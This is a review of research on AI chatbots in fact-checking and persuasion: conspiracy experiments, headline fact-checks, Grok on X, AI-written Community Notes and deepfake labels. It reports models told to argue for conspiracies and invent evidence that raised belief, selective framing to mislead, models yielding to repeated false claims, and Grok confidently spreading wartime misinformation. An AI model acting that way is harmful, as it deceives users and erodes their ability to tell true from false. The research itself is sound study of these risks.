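If facts persuade people, invented facts might too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of the model GPT-4o and changed belief as follows, on a scale from 0 to 100:

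| Version of GPT-4o | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the model wasn't instructed to be accurate, it was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. People apparently respond to what looks like evidence and can't check it during the conversation. In the first experiment, however, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the effect, leaving people about 6 points less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start.

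Telling the model to be accurate reduced its ability to mislead by about two thirds. In roughly 15 percent of conversations, it did not promote the theory and often argued against it. In the rest, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out context.

The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to argue for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. How much a private conversation helps a reader therefore depends on which model they use and who wrote its instructions.

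Participants in this experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. After the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would probably publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably publish one opposing it rose by 22. The chatbot had much less effect when it argued for the theory. With the three models that usually complied, the proportion who would probably publish a supporting post rose by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People who had come to find a theory more plausible were apparently still reluctant to promote it.

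Arguing against the theory also reduced intentions to share it, on average, among people whose belief had not fallen. This seems to contradict premise 3, that correct information changes what people share only by changing their beliefs. These people may have worried more about looking foolish, as the reputation account predicts. But the conversation could also have reminded them to think about accuracy, and some may have become more doubtful without changing their rating. They also started out unsure, whereas Petra is certain that her post is false. The researchers did not observe real posts because they thought it unethical to encourage people to publish conspiracy theories.

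### When the fact-check is wrong

A chatbot meant to help people can still mislead them when it makes mistakes. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said which headlines they believed, and another said which they would share. Some people in each group also saw ChatGPT's fact-check of each headline.

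The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5 in early 2023, and it could not search the web for recent news. It correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but recognised only three of the 20 true ones. Its answers had these effects:

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief (percentage points) | Change in willingness to share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | No clear change | +11.1 |
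| True | Unsure | 13 | No clear change | No clear change |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 | No clear change |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| False | False | 18 | No clear change | No clear change |

On average, the fact-checks reduced people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance, and left sharing discernment almost unchanged. Most of that drop came from two kinds of answer. The AI labeled four of the 20 true headlines false, which lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points (4/20 × 12.8). It gave uncertain answers about two of the 20 false headlines, which raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points. The second effect rests on only two headlines, so it may not hold for others.

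Fact-checks written by the researchers improved belief discernment by 18 points and sharing discernment by 9, mainly by making people more confident in true headlines. This suggests that the AI failed largely because it could rarely confirm that a true headline was true, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the researchers' fact-checks were always right and were tested a year later.

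Newer models do this much better. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans a chatbot that used GPT-5.1 and could search the web. Participants rated their trust in recent political headlines from 1 to 5, questioned the chatbot about each headline, then rated the headline again. The chatbot judged 80 to 91 percent of headlines correctly, depending on its version and the type of headline. In the first of two studies, a correct verdict raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 points and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78.

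Wrong verdicts were persuasive too. They lowered trust in true headlines by 0.96 points and raised trust in false ones by 0.45. If a chatbot is right about a fraction *a* of true headlines and calls the rest false, these averages imply that it changes trust in true headlines by

0.93*a* − 0.96(1 − *a*)

This gives a gain of 0.74 when *a* is 0.9, but about zero when *a* is 0.5. The older ChatGPT called three of the true headlines true and four false, so by the same reasoning the effects of its right and wrong verdicts on them would nearly have cancelled out. Greater accuracy could therefore explain much of the difference between the two studies. He and colleagues add that their headlines were more recent and that their participants could ask follow-up questions, whereas DeVerna's saw only fixed answers.

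He and colleagues measured trust in headlines, not sharing or intentions to share. They also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so demand effects may have inflated the results.

### Chatbots with political views

The chatbots in this experiment also had a political slant. One used mostly left-leaning news sites and the other mostly right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to express the matching views. In the first study, every participant used both. Correct verdicts lowered trust in false headlines about equally whether or not the chatbot seemed to share the participant's politics. The slant mattered somewhat for true headlines that suited the other party. A chatbot with politics distant from the participant's raised trust in those headlines less than a moderate one did.

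Encouragingly, this suggests that Ruth could accept a correction about the senator from a chatbot that seems to support her. But both chatbots had to cite fact-checking organisations where possible, and both usually reached the right verdict. A chatbot that relied only on partisan sources might make more mistakes, and people might believe those mistakes too.

Other research found that existing beliefs matter more. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) found that these beliefs limit the effect of automated corrections, although less so when people learn that the system is 97 percent accurate. Prior beliefs were also related to how reliable people thought the system was after it had corrected them. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), Americans used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. How credible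 they found the claims and ChatGPT's answers depended mainly on their own characteristics, including whether they already accepted the scientific consensus.

Corrections may affect trust as well as belief. If an accurate chatbot corrects Ruth several times, she might learn to rely on it, but she might also decide it is biased because it keeps disagreeing with her. One conversation about one post can't show which is more likely.

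### Sounding trustworthy

A chatbot's conversational manner can also make people trust it more than they should. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people test what they were told was a new AI health assistant. It gave each person a wrong answer, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the wrong information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

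Some participants also saw a warning icon or a button for checking the answer. The icon alone did not reduce trust, but people who clicked the button became more sceptical and were less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the participants checked the answer when they had the choice. Some may have clicked because they already doubted the answer, so the effect of an optional button is hard to determine. The reported results cover credibility and belief but not sharing.

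People can also push a chatbot towards a wrong answer. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven language models in which the user kept repeating the same false statement. The models agreed with it in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of their responses, and some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. Someone who wants confirmation may therefore get it by persisting, especially from a weaker model.

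### Who asks

The researchers recruited participants and usually required them to talk to the chatbot or see its verdict. Outside an experiment, Ruth has to wonder whether the post is true before she asks about it. Costello and colleagues concede in their 2024 study that few entrenched believers are likely to choose such a conversation. Even some recruited participants left early. In the experiment after the first assassination attempt on Trump, 32 people dropped out of the group that discussed their theory, compared with three in the group that discussed cats and dogs. Those who left had been no more conspiratorial than the others, so they may just have found the conversation tedious or annoying.

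People who choose to see fact-checks may differ from those who don't. Some of DeVerna's participants could choose whether to see each fact-check. About half of them opened nearly all of the fact-checks, and the rest opened only a few. When people opened the fact-check of a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly rejected, they were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who had left it closed. People who opened fact-checks were also more willing to share every type of headline. These results show that many people see a correct verdict and still disagree with it, but not that the fact-checks backfired, because people may mostly have checked headlines that they already believed or wanted to share.

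People also choose who does the checking. In the second study by He and colleagues, participants picked one of the two chatbots after seeing examples of the news sites each used. Most liberals (89 percent) chose the left-leaning one, and most conservatives (64 percent) chose the right-leaning one. These choices did little harm here because both chatbots were fairly accurate.

An invented example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose 100 readers believe Petra's post. Half are open-minded, and a chatbot would convince 50 percent of them. The other half are committed to the claim, and the chatbot would convince 10 percent of them. In an experiment where everyone had to use the chatbot, it would convince 30 people. If only 20 percent of the open-minded readers and 2 percent of the committed ones chose to use it, it would convince about five. A study of those users would find a success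 rate of nearly half, compared with 30 percent in the experiment, even though the chatbot convinced only a sixth as many readers.

Participant selection is an even bigger problem when studying people who knowingly share falsehoods. The 2024 study excluded anyone who rated their theory below 50, and the later experiments recruited people who believed a theory, suspected one or were unsure. Someone who shares a theory while admitting that it is false would not have qualified. The headline experiments probably included some people like Petra, but did not analyse them separately. In these experiments, different participants were asked about belief and sharing, or nobody was asked about sharing at all.

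Petra also has no reason to ask a chatbot about the vote, unlike the man who shares the post just in case. To find out how private fact-checks affect people who knowingly share falsehoods, researchers would have to recruit people who have shared posts they admit are false. They could then give a random half an AI's verdict on new posts and, with permission, record what everyone in the study shares afterward.

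Premise 4 is still doubtful because accurate chatbots can teach the truth to readers who use them. It is harder to reach people who don't ask a chatbot. Costello and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI accounts could reply to false posts on social media.

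## AI fact-checks in public threads

On X, people who doubt a post already reply with messages such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posts an answer underneath. If one of the senator's supporters does this under Petra's post, Petra and her friends can all read the answer, whereas only the supporter would see the answer to a question asked privately.

Petra learns nothing new about the vote from the AI's answer. But according to the reputation model, she might hold back from sharing the false claim if she expects enough of her friends to see the answer, believe it and mind that she shared a falsehood.

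### Who asks, and how good the answers are

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that the latest version of the paper covers 1,555,275 requests made between February and September 2025. In an earlier version, such requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two chatbots.

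People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans than posts by Democrats, and both bots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate. Republicans were therefore not using the bots only to attack Democrats. They may have wanted to check their own side's claims, or may have seen more posts by Republicans.

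The researchers compared Grok's verdicts on 188 posts with those of three professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. Because the fact-checkers disagreed with one another about as often as Grok disagreed with them, many of the posts must have been hard to classify, and Grok's 42 percent disagreement rate shouldn't be read as its error rate.

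The two bots gave opposite verdicts on 13.6 percent of the posts they both rated, so a sharer who dislikes one bot's answer can sometimes get a more favorable one from the other. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, also reports that the bots rated as true 21 to 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes had called misleading.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Users on X always know which bot is answering, so some of Petra's friends may judge the answer by what they think of Grok.

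### Small audiences

Most of her friends would probably never see the fact-check. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the first three months after X introduced the feature in March 2025. Grok's median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,735 exchanges from later that year and found that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. The posts that started those threads had a median of 39,304 views.

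Most of Grok's answers reached few people, partly because users tend to call on it late. In Mei's data, the median request came 7.8 hours after the thread began, when most people had moved on, and about half of the requests were deep inside a thread. Grok also answered only about 62 percent of the posts that tagged it. A few answers did reach many people, which raised the average number of views (147) far above the median.

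The 20 people who see a typical answer may include the person who wrote the false post. But if Petra reposted a stranger's claim, the answer appears in the stranger's thread, and her friends have to open that thread to see it.

### Asking a question or winning an argument

The words "is this true?" can express real doubt or mock the person who wrote the post. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 verification requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and had a language model judge whether each one was sincere. The model classified 24.4 percent as rhetorical or as containing no question. Bobek and colleagues found fewer insincere requests, but they used different categories, classifying 9.9 percent of all messages to Grok as humour and 0.4 percent as harassment.

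Mei and colleagues found that 21.7 percent of exchanges involved fact-checking and that users sought support for their own arguments in 18.9 percent. An exchange could belong to both categories. In one thread, a user kept asking Grok for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time, and used the lists to make a point. Users who disagreed with an answer often argued with Grok, and some called it a tool of Musk or of the mainstream media.

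Most requests therefore seem intended to get information, but a substantial minority are made to argue with someone. A hostile request can still help readers, because Petra's friends learn the same facts whether the person who asked was curious or wanted to humiliate her. The motive matters more for her reputation, since her friends may sympathise with her and treat the correction as an attack on their side if an opponent of her party asked Grok in order to embarrass her.

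Using Grok may also make correcting someone less unpleasant. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that used Grok, on topics such as vaccines and election fraud. Within 24 hours, 72 percent of the people who wrote their own corrections had received at least one personal attack, compared with none of those who used Grok.

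With a sample of 50, the true rate of attacks on people who use Grok could still be about 7 percent. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. Caramancion counted a request such as "is this true?" as a correction if the post was false, and a question is usually less provocative than telling someone they are wrong. Angry users may also have insulted Grok instead of the person who called on it, and those insults would not have counted.

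If the difference is real, more people may be willing to challenge falsehoods, and more sharers will face a challenge. But a polite question from a stranger may embarrass Petra less than a friend telling her in their own words that she has shared a lie. None of these studies tracked whether people shared fewer falsehoods after users questioned their posts. By August 2026, 11.5 percent of the posts in Wack and Warren's collection were no longer available, but some people would have deleted their posts anyway, and others had made their accounts private.

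### How a Community Note appears

A Community Note is harder to miss than a reply from Grok because X displays it with the post. Volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X averaged these ratings, the side with more raters could decide which notes appeared.

X instead uses a method that Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe as rewarding agreement between people who have disagreed in the past. In simplified form, it models each rating as

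rating = m + u + h + f × g

Here *m* is the average rating across the whole system, and *u* is how generous this rater usually is. The rater's viewpoint, *f*, comes from their past ratings and closely matches their left-right political position, and *g* is the note's appeal to that viewpoint. The remaining term, *h*, is the note's helpfulness score, and X displays the note only if *h* is high enough.

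Suppose *m* is 0.4, *u* is 0 for everyone, and *f* is 1 for the senator's supporters and −1 for her opponents. Ninety supporters rate a sarcastic note under Petra's post as helpful, and ten opponents rate it as unhelpful. Its average rating is 0.9, but the formula gives it a *g* of 0.5 and an *h* of only 0.1. A plain note that links to the voting record averages 0.8 from each side, so its *g* is 0 and its *h* is 0.4. X is therefore more likely to display the plain note, even though its average is lower.

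This rule should make notes more convincing to Petra's friends, because people who usually agree with them have approved the notes. But it also blocks most notes. Roughly 90 percent never appear, according to Indicator. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that people asked Grok to verify, 15.6 percent had received a note and only 3.3 percent had one on display. Those notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, which usually answered within about a minute.

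### Posts that people wrongly doubt

X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers can also write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but X does not display these, however highly raters score them. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none of them.

People often doubt things that are true. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 percent of posts true. Those verdicts could be wrong, but in a sample of claims Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with about 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones.

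A public answer from Grok might therefore help readers trust accurate reports as well as reject false ones. That would improve public knowledge without depending on Petra, contrary to premise 4. However, Wack and Warren did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Only 30.4 percent of the answers named a source or gave a link, so readers often had little evidence beyond the answer itself.

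Notes have an advantage when a post is accurate but misleading. Of the notes displayed under posts that Grok had judged true, 37.4 percent addressed the framing, missing context or details rather than the central claim.

### What notes do to sharing

People repost a false post less once it has a note. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how posts with notes would have spread without them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. But notes reduced a post's average total views 48 hours later by only about 5.5 percent, from 2.89 million to 2.73 million, and that total includes views from before the note appeared.

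*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) mentions two analyses by one group of researchers. The first found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61 percent, while the later one found no effect on engagement. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a note can't undo reposts made before it appears.

The 46 percent is not the proportion of people who changed their minds, because each repost that doesn't happen also leaves fewer people with the chance to repost. The studies also don't show whether people held back because they learned that the claim was false, stopped to think or worried about looking foolish. Only the last reason would mean that notes deter people who knowingly share falsehoods.

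Miller and colleagues cite an estimate that notes increase the odds of an author deleting a misleading post by 103 percent. If 5 in 100 authors would have deleted their posts anyway, about 10 in 100 would do so after a note. Embarrassment may explain only some of the five extra deletions, as with the deletions on Facebook.

Users' behavior after a correction is more informative, and the evidence on it is discouraging. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) followed users for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, and compared them with users whose similar posts had no notes. Corrected users did not clearly post fewer misleading claims afterwards. Their total number of posts did not clearly change either, even after repeated corrections. The Italian politicians and French Facebook users,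 by contrast, became more careful after fact-checks.

One explanation is that receiving a note does an author little harm. Bobek and Pröllochs (2025), in *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, found that followers tend to stay with authors who receive notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system, cites evidence that people with small followings often gain followers after a note. It also cites a study in which people who received notes posted less often and seemed to put more thought into later posts, so the findings on how notes affect authors are mixed.

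Another explanation is that people can expect their false posts to go uncorrected. In the earlier example where half of her friends would disapprove, Petra gained 2 from sharing and expected to lose 4.5 with a visible correction or 0.5 without one, so she would not share if she were sure of being corrected. But X displayed notes on only 7 percent of the posts that Grok had judged false in Wack and Warren's sample. With a 7 percent chance of a note, her expected loss is 0.07 × 4.5 + 0.93 × 0.5, or about 0.8, so she shares the post. The chance of a note would have to exceed 37.5 percent to deter her.

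Notes seem to reduce reposts more than they reduce later falsehoods by the original posters. This may be because a repost of a claim that already has a note is certain to be corrected, while a new falsehood might not be. But the same pattern would appear if most people who repost false claims were sincere and simply believed the note.

### Notes written by AI

AI could make corrections more likely by writing more notes. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, which human volunteers then rate in the usual way. A new system must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes, including checks that the links work and that the notes stick to the claim. After that, volunteers' ratings of its notes determine how many it may submit.

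Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's parent company, describe the largest of these systems. It uses two versions of Grok to research posts and draft notes, and other models to discard drafts that volunteers would probably reject. It deletes a note if the first few ratings are poor. In June 2026, the system wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that X displayed.

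This system also connects requests to Grok with Community Notes. In the spring of 2025, Bobek and colleagues found that only 4.9 percent of the posts people asked Grok about had received a note, and that posts with more requests were no more likely to get a helpful one. X now treats messages such as "@grok is this true?" as a sign that a post may need a note, and passes those posts to the AI writers. A request that only 20 people see could therefore lead to a correction shown to every later reader of the post.

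Volunteers who rate notes on X generally like the ones written by AI. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of their models, the advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones, partly because the AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes arrived later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

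Volunteers rate notes for helpfulness, which doesn't always match accuracy. An AI trained to win their approval might learn to avoid correct but unwelcome notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it predates AI note writers.

### Whether Grok displaced human volunteers

More AI notes may not mean more corrections overall if people stop writing their own. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok launched on X to predict how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, there were fewer notes, ratings, contributors and requests for notes than predicted. Renault and colleagues also noticed a large drop in proposed notes, but said their data could not show that Grok caused it.

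The decline in notes began in February 2025, the month before Grok's launch, so Grok cannot have started it. That same month, Musk claimed without evidence that people were gaming the system. NBC News reported that volunteers wrote nearly 120,000 notes in January and fewer than 60,000 in May. A trend based on the three months before the launch would include the January peak, which makes the later fall harder to interpret. Grok may still have made the decline worse, because someone who can get an answer in a minute has less reason to spend half an hour writing a note that will probably never appear.

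The number of displayed notes has since recovered. Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86 percent more new notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer joined. In June 2026, 42 percent of posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI, but 30 percent had notes only from humans, and these were often on topics that moved fast or required more background knowledge. Every note also depends on volunteers to rate it, so if they lose interest because AI writes most of the notes, the AI notes will stop appearing too.

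### Errors during wars and breaking news

Grok has made some of its worst mistakes when people most wanted quick answers. Glauser cites 2025 Al Jazeera reporting that Grok struggled to recognise AI-generated images of conflicts and wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and fighting continued until a ceasefire on 8 April. Manipulated content spread much further than in earlier conflicts, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). Mantzarlis writes in *Who gets Grokked the most?* (2026) that Grok confidently spread misinformation about the American strikes, as it had about the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and the killing of Alex Pretti. X's head of product has publicly corrected Grok.

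A wrong AI answer in a public thread can harm an honest person. The Al Jazeera article *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes a user who told another "You're sharing fake photos" and cited an answer from Grok. Grok had also wrongly said that the pictures dated from the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021.

Notes can cause similar trouble before raters have approved them. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a draft note wrongly disputed the date of a protest video. Only some users could see the draft, but screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, and people accused the television channel MSNBC of manipulation.

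Such mistakes also weaken the threat to people who knowingly share falsehoods. Suppose half of the posts people question are false, and Grok rejects 80 percent of the false ones and 10 percent of the true ones. A post it rejects then has an 89 percent chance of being false. If Grok rejects only 60 percent of false posts but 30 percent of true ones during a crisis, that chance falls to 67 percent. Petra could then more plausibly tell her friends that Grok had made another mistake.

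Her claim about the senator is easy to check because an official record settles it. Li and Bakker found that AI notes did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where there are established sources, but had little or no advantage over human notes on posts about AI-generated content. Established sources rarely cover a new war photograph, so a chatbot that searches the web may find nothing to compare it with.

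## Deepfake detection and labels

When no established source covers a new photograph, people can still examine the file. Suppose Petra shares an AI-generated picture of the senator padlocking a veterans' hospital. Software might detect that AI made it, and the platform might label it as AI-generated. If Petra made the picture herself, she already knows this, but some of her friends may have mistaken it for a photograph.

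### Detectors, provenance records and labels

A detector estimates from a file's contents whether AI made or altered it. Developers usually train detectors on many genuine and AI-made examples, so that they learn to find traces too slight for people to see. A detector can examine any file, whoever made it. But it may miss fakes from a new image generator that leaves different traces, and compressing or cropping a picture can destroy the traces. It may also flag an ordinary photograph as fake because somebody sharpened it.

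Provenance tools rely on information that someone adds to a file when they make it. C2PA, a technical standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches the file's contents. The record is easy to lose, however, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and platforms may strip it out. A watermark, such as the SynthID mark that Google's AI tools add, is harder to remove because it is a hidden pattern in the picture itself. But a watermark can identify only pictures from tools that add it, and a person who wants to deceive people can use a different tool.

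None of this shows that a picture is presented truthfully. A genuine photograph of the senator locking her office could have a valid C2PA record and a false caption saying the door belongs to a hospital.

A label is the message viewers see, such as "AI-generated". A platform may base it on a detector, a provenance record, a fact-checker's verdict or the uploader's admission. Even a correct label can fail, because viewers may overlook it, misunderstand it or not care.

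### Results outside the laboratory

Many people ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images. Several chatbots gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact wrote about the claims, so a published fact-check doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Comparing a picture with real photographs can help. After a passenger nearly went through a broken window on a Ryanair plane, people widely shared a picture of the damage. The incident was real, but according to Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane*, the picture was AI-generated and didn't match real photographs of the window.

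Chatbots also misjudge genuine pictures, as Grok did with war photographs. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, and where and when it was taken. The chatbots often answered incorrectly. The test included versions of ChatGPT from 2025, and newer models may do better.

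Specialised tools can be inconsistent too. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of an arrested activist in tears. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that Google's SynthID checker first identified the picture as altered with Google's AI tools, but later classified it as authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy.

### When fakes are rare

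If fakes are rare, even an accurate detector will mostly flag genuine pictures. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 pictures and 1 percent of them are fake. Its (invented) detector catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine pictures:

| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Of the 590 flagged pictures, 495 are genuine, or 84 percent. In general, let *p* be the fraction of pictures that are fake, *h* the fraction of fakes that the detector catches, and *f* the fraction of genuine pictures that it wrongly flags. The fraction of flagged pictures that are genuine is then

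f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + hp)

To reduce this to 10 percent in the example, the platform would need a detector that wrongly flags only about one in a thousand genuine pictures.

The same detector is much more useful for pictures that someone already has reason to doubt. Nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks is AI-generated content, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). If a quarter of the pictures in the example were fake, only 14 percent of the flagged ones would be genuine. Fact-checkers choose suspicious material, so the proportion of fakes in an ordinary feed is probably much lower.

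A platform could also run a second detector on the 590 flagged pictures. If it were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, it would flag 115 of them, and about 25 of those would be genuine. But developers often train detectors on similar examples, so two detectors may well make the same mistakes.

### Fakes that don't need to deceive

Some fakes work only if people believe them. A fabricated video of the senator taking a bribe would do much less for Petra if all her friends knew it was fake. But people also share AI images that nobody could mistake for photographs, and a detector would add nothing there. *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (Huo, 2024) describes pictures of Donald Trump cuddling cats and ducks, which spread after he repeated baseless claims that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. Renée DiResta,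 who studies online propaganda, told Huo that people use such images to signal support for a candidate, much as fans do.

Other images look real, but the people who share them don't care whether they are. In October 2024, after Hurricane Helene, a picture of a crying girl holding a puppy in a boat received millions of views on X. Many who responded to it were Republicans eager to criticise the Biden administration's handling of the disaster. Other users noticed malformed limbs and blurring. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Girl With Puppy* (2024) reports that the detector TrueMedia found "substantial evidence" that AI had generated the picture. X users added a Community Note saying that the picture was probably AI-generated.

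Detection therefore worked, but people responded to it in different ways. Senator Mike Lee of Utah and some others deleted their posts. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member, kept hers. "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter," she wrote, adding that the picture was "emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through". 404 Media describes others who knew the picture was AI-generated but didn't care, because it suited their view of the government's response.

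Kremer's defence resembles that of the veteran, who excused a false claim because he thought its general point was true. She may have believed the picture when she first posted it. If so, she made an honest mistake at first but kept spreading the picture after learning the truth, which is closer to knowingly sharing a falsehood. A more accurate detector would have made no difference. Her general point would have been hard to refute, because the hurricane did cause great suffering. An AI system could have offered her a genuine photograph of the flood instead, though she might have found it less moving.

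Two politicians are too few to show how common each response is. It is also unclear whether Lee deleted his post because he had believed the picture or because he was embarrassed to have shared a fake. People who saw the note could still learn that the girl probably didn't exist, whatever Kremer thought about it.

### An official account

The activist in the White House picture was Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead a protest at a church in Minnesota. According to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem first posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong's expression was neutral. About half an hour later, the White House posted an altered version in which tears ran down her face, and called her a "far-left agitator" in the caption. Vice President JD Vance reposted it.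 When CBS News asked whether the picture was altered, the press office sent a link to a post in which a spokesman called it a meme and said that "the memes will continue".

Calling the picture a meme suggests that nobody should have taken it literally. That may be fair for the cartoonlike AI images that, according to Fortune (2026), the White House had also posted. But this picture was highly realistic, and NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* notes that it had no watermark or other sign of editing. Anyone who hadn't seen Noem's post could easily have believed it. Much like Petra's excuse that she only reposted someone else's words, calling the picture a meme lets the sharer disown a claim that some viewers will believe.

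A label could have informed those viewers, but the best evidence came from genuine material rather than software. The SynthID checker had given conflicting answers, and comparing the two pictures settled the question. Fortune reports that Levy Armstrong also released her own video of the arrest. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid told CBS News that such posts also make it harder for the public to trust anything the White House shares. A label wouldn't repair that harm, which could occur even if everyone recognised the picture as fake.

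### Warnings and judgements of guilt

A fake may still influence people who know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 673 participants in total. In the first two, Americans watched what looked like a secretly filmed video of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting he had taken a bribe. Some people saw a real video of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with another actor's face. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

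Before the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist or a specific warning that this video was one. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning that it was impossible to say. The second experiment produced these results:

| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
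| Fake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Fake | General | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Fake | Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real | General | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real | Specific | 1.29 | 65.8% |
| Confession inaudible | None | −0.29 | 10.4% |

Without a warning, the fake video raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points compared with the control group. With a specific warning, it raised the rating by 0.91 points, a reduction of a little over 60 percent. The third experiment, in which a fictional vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat, had similar results. In all three experiments, about half of the participants who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it when they judged the person guilty.

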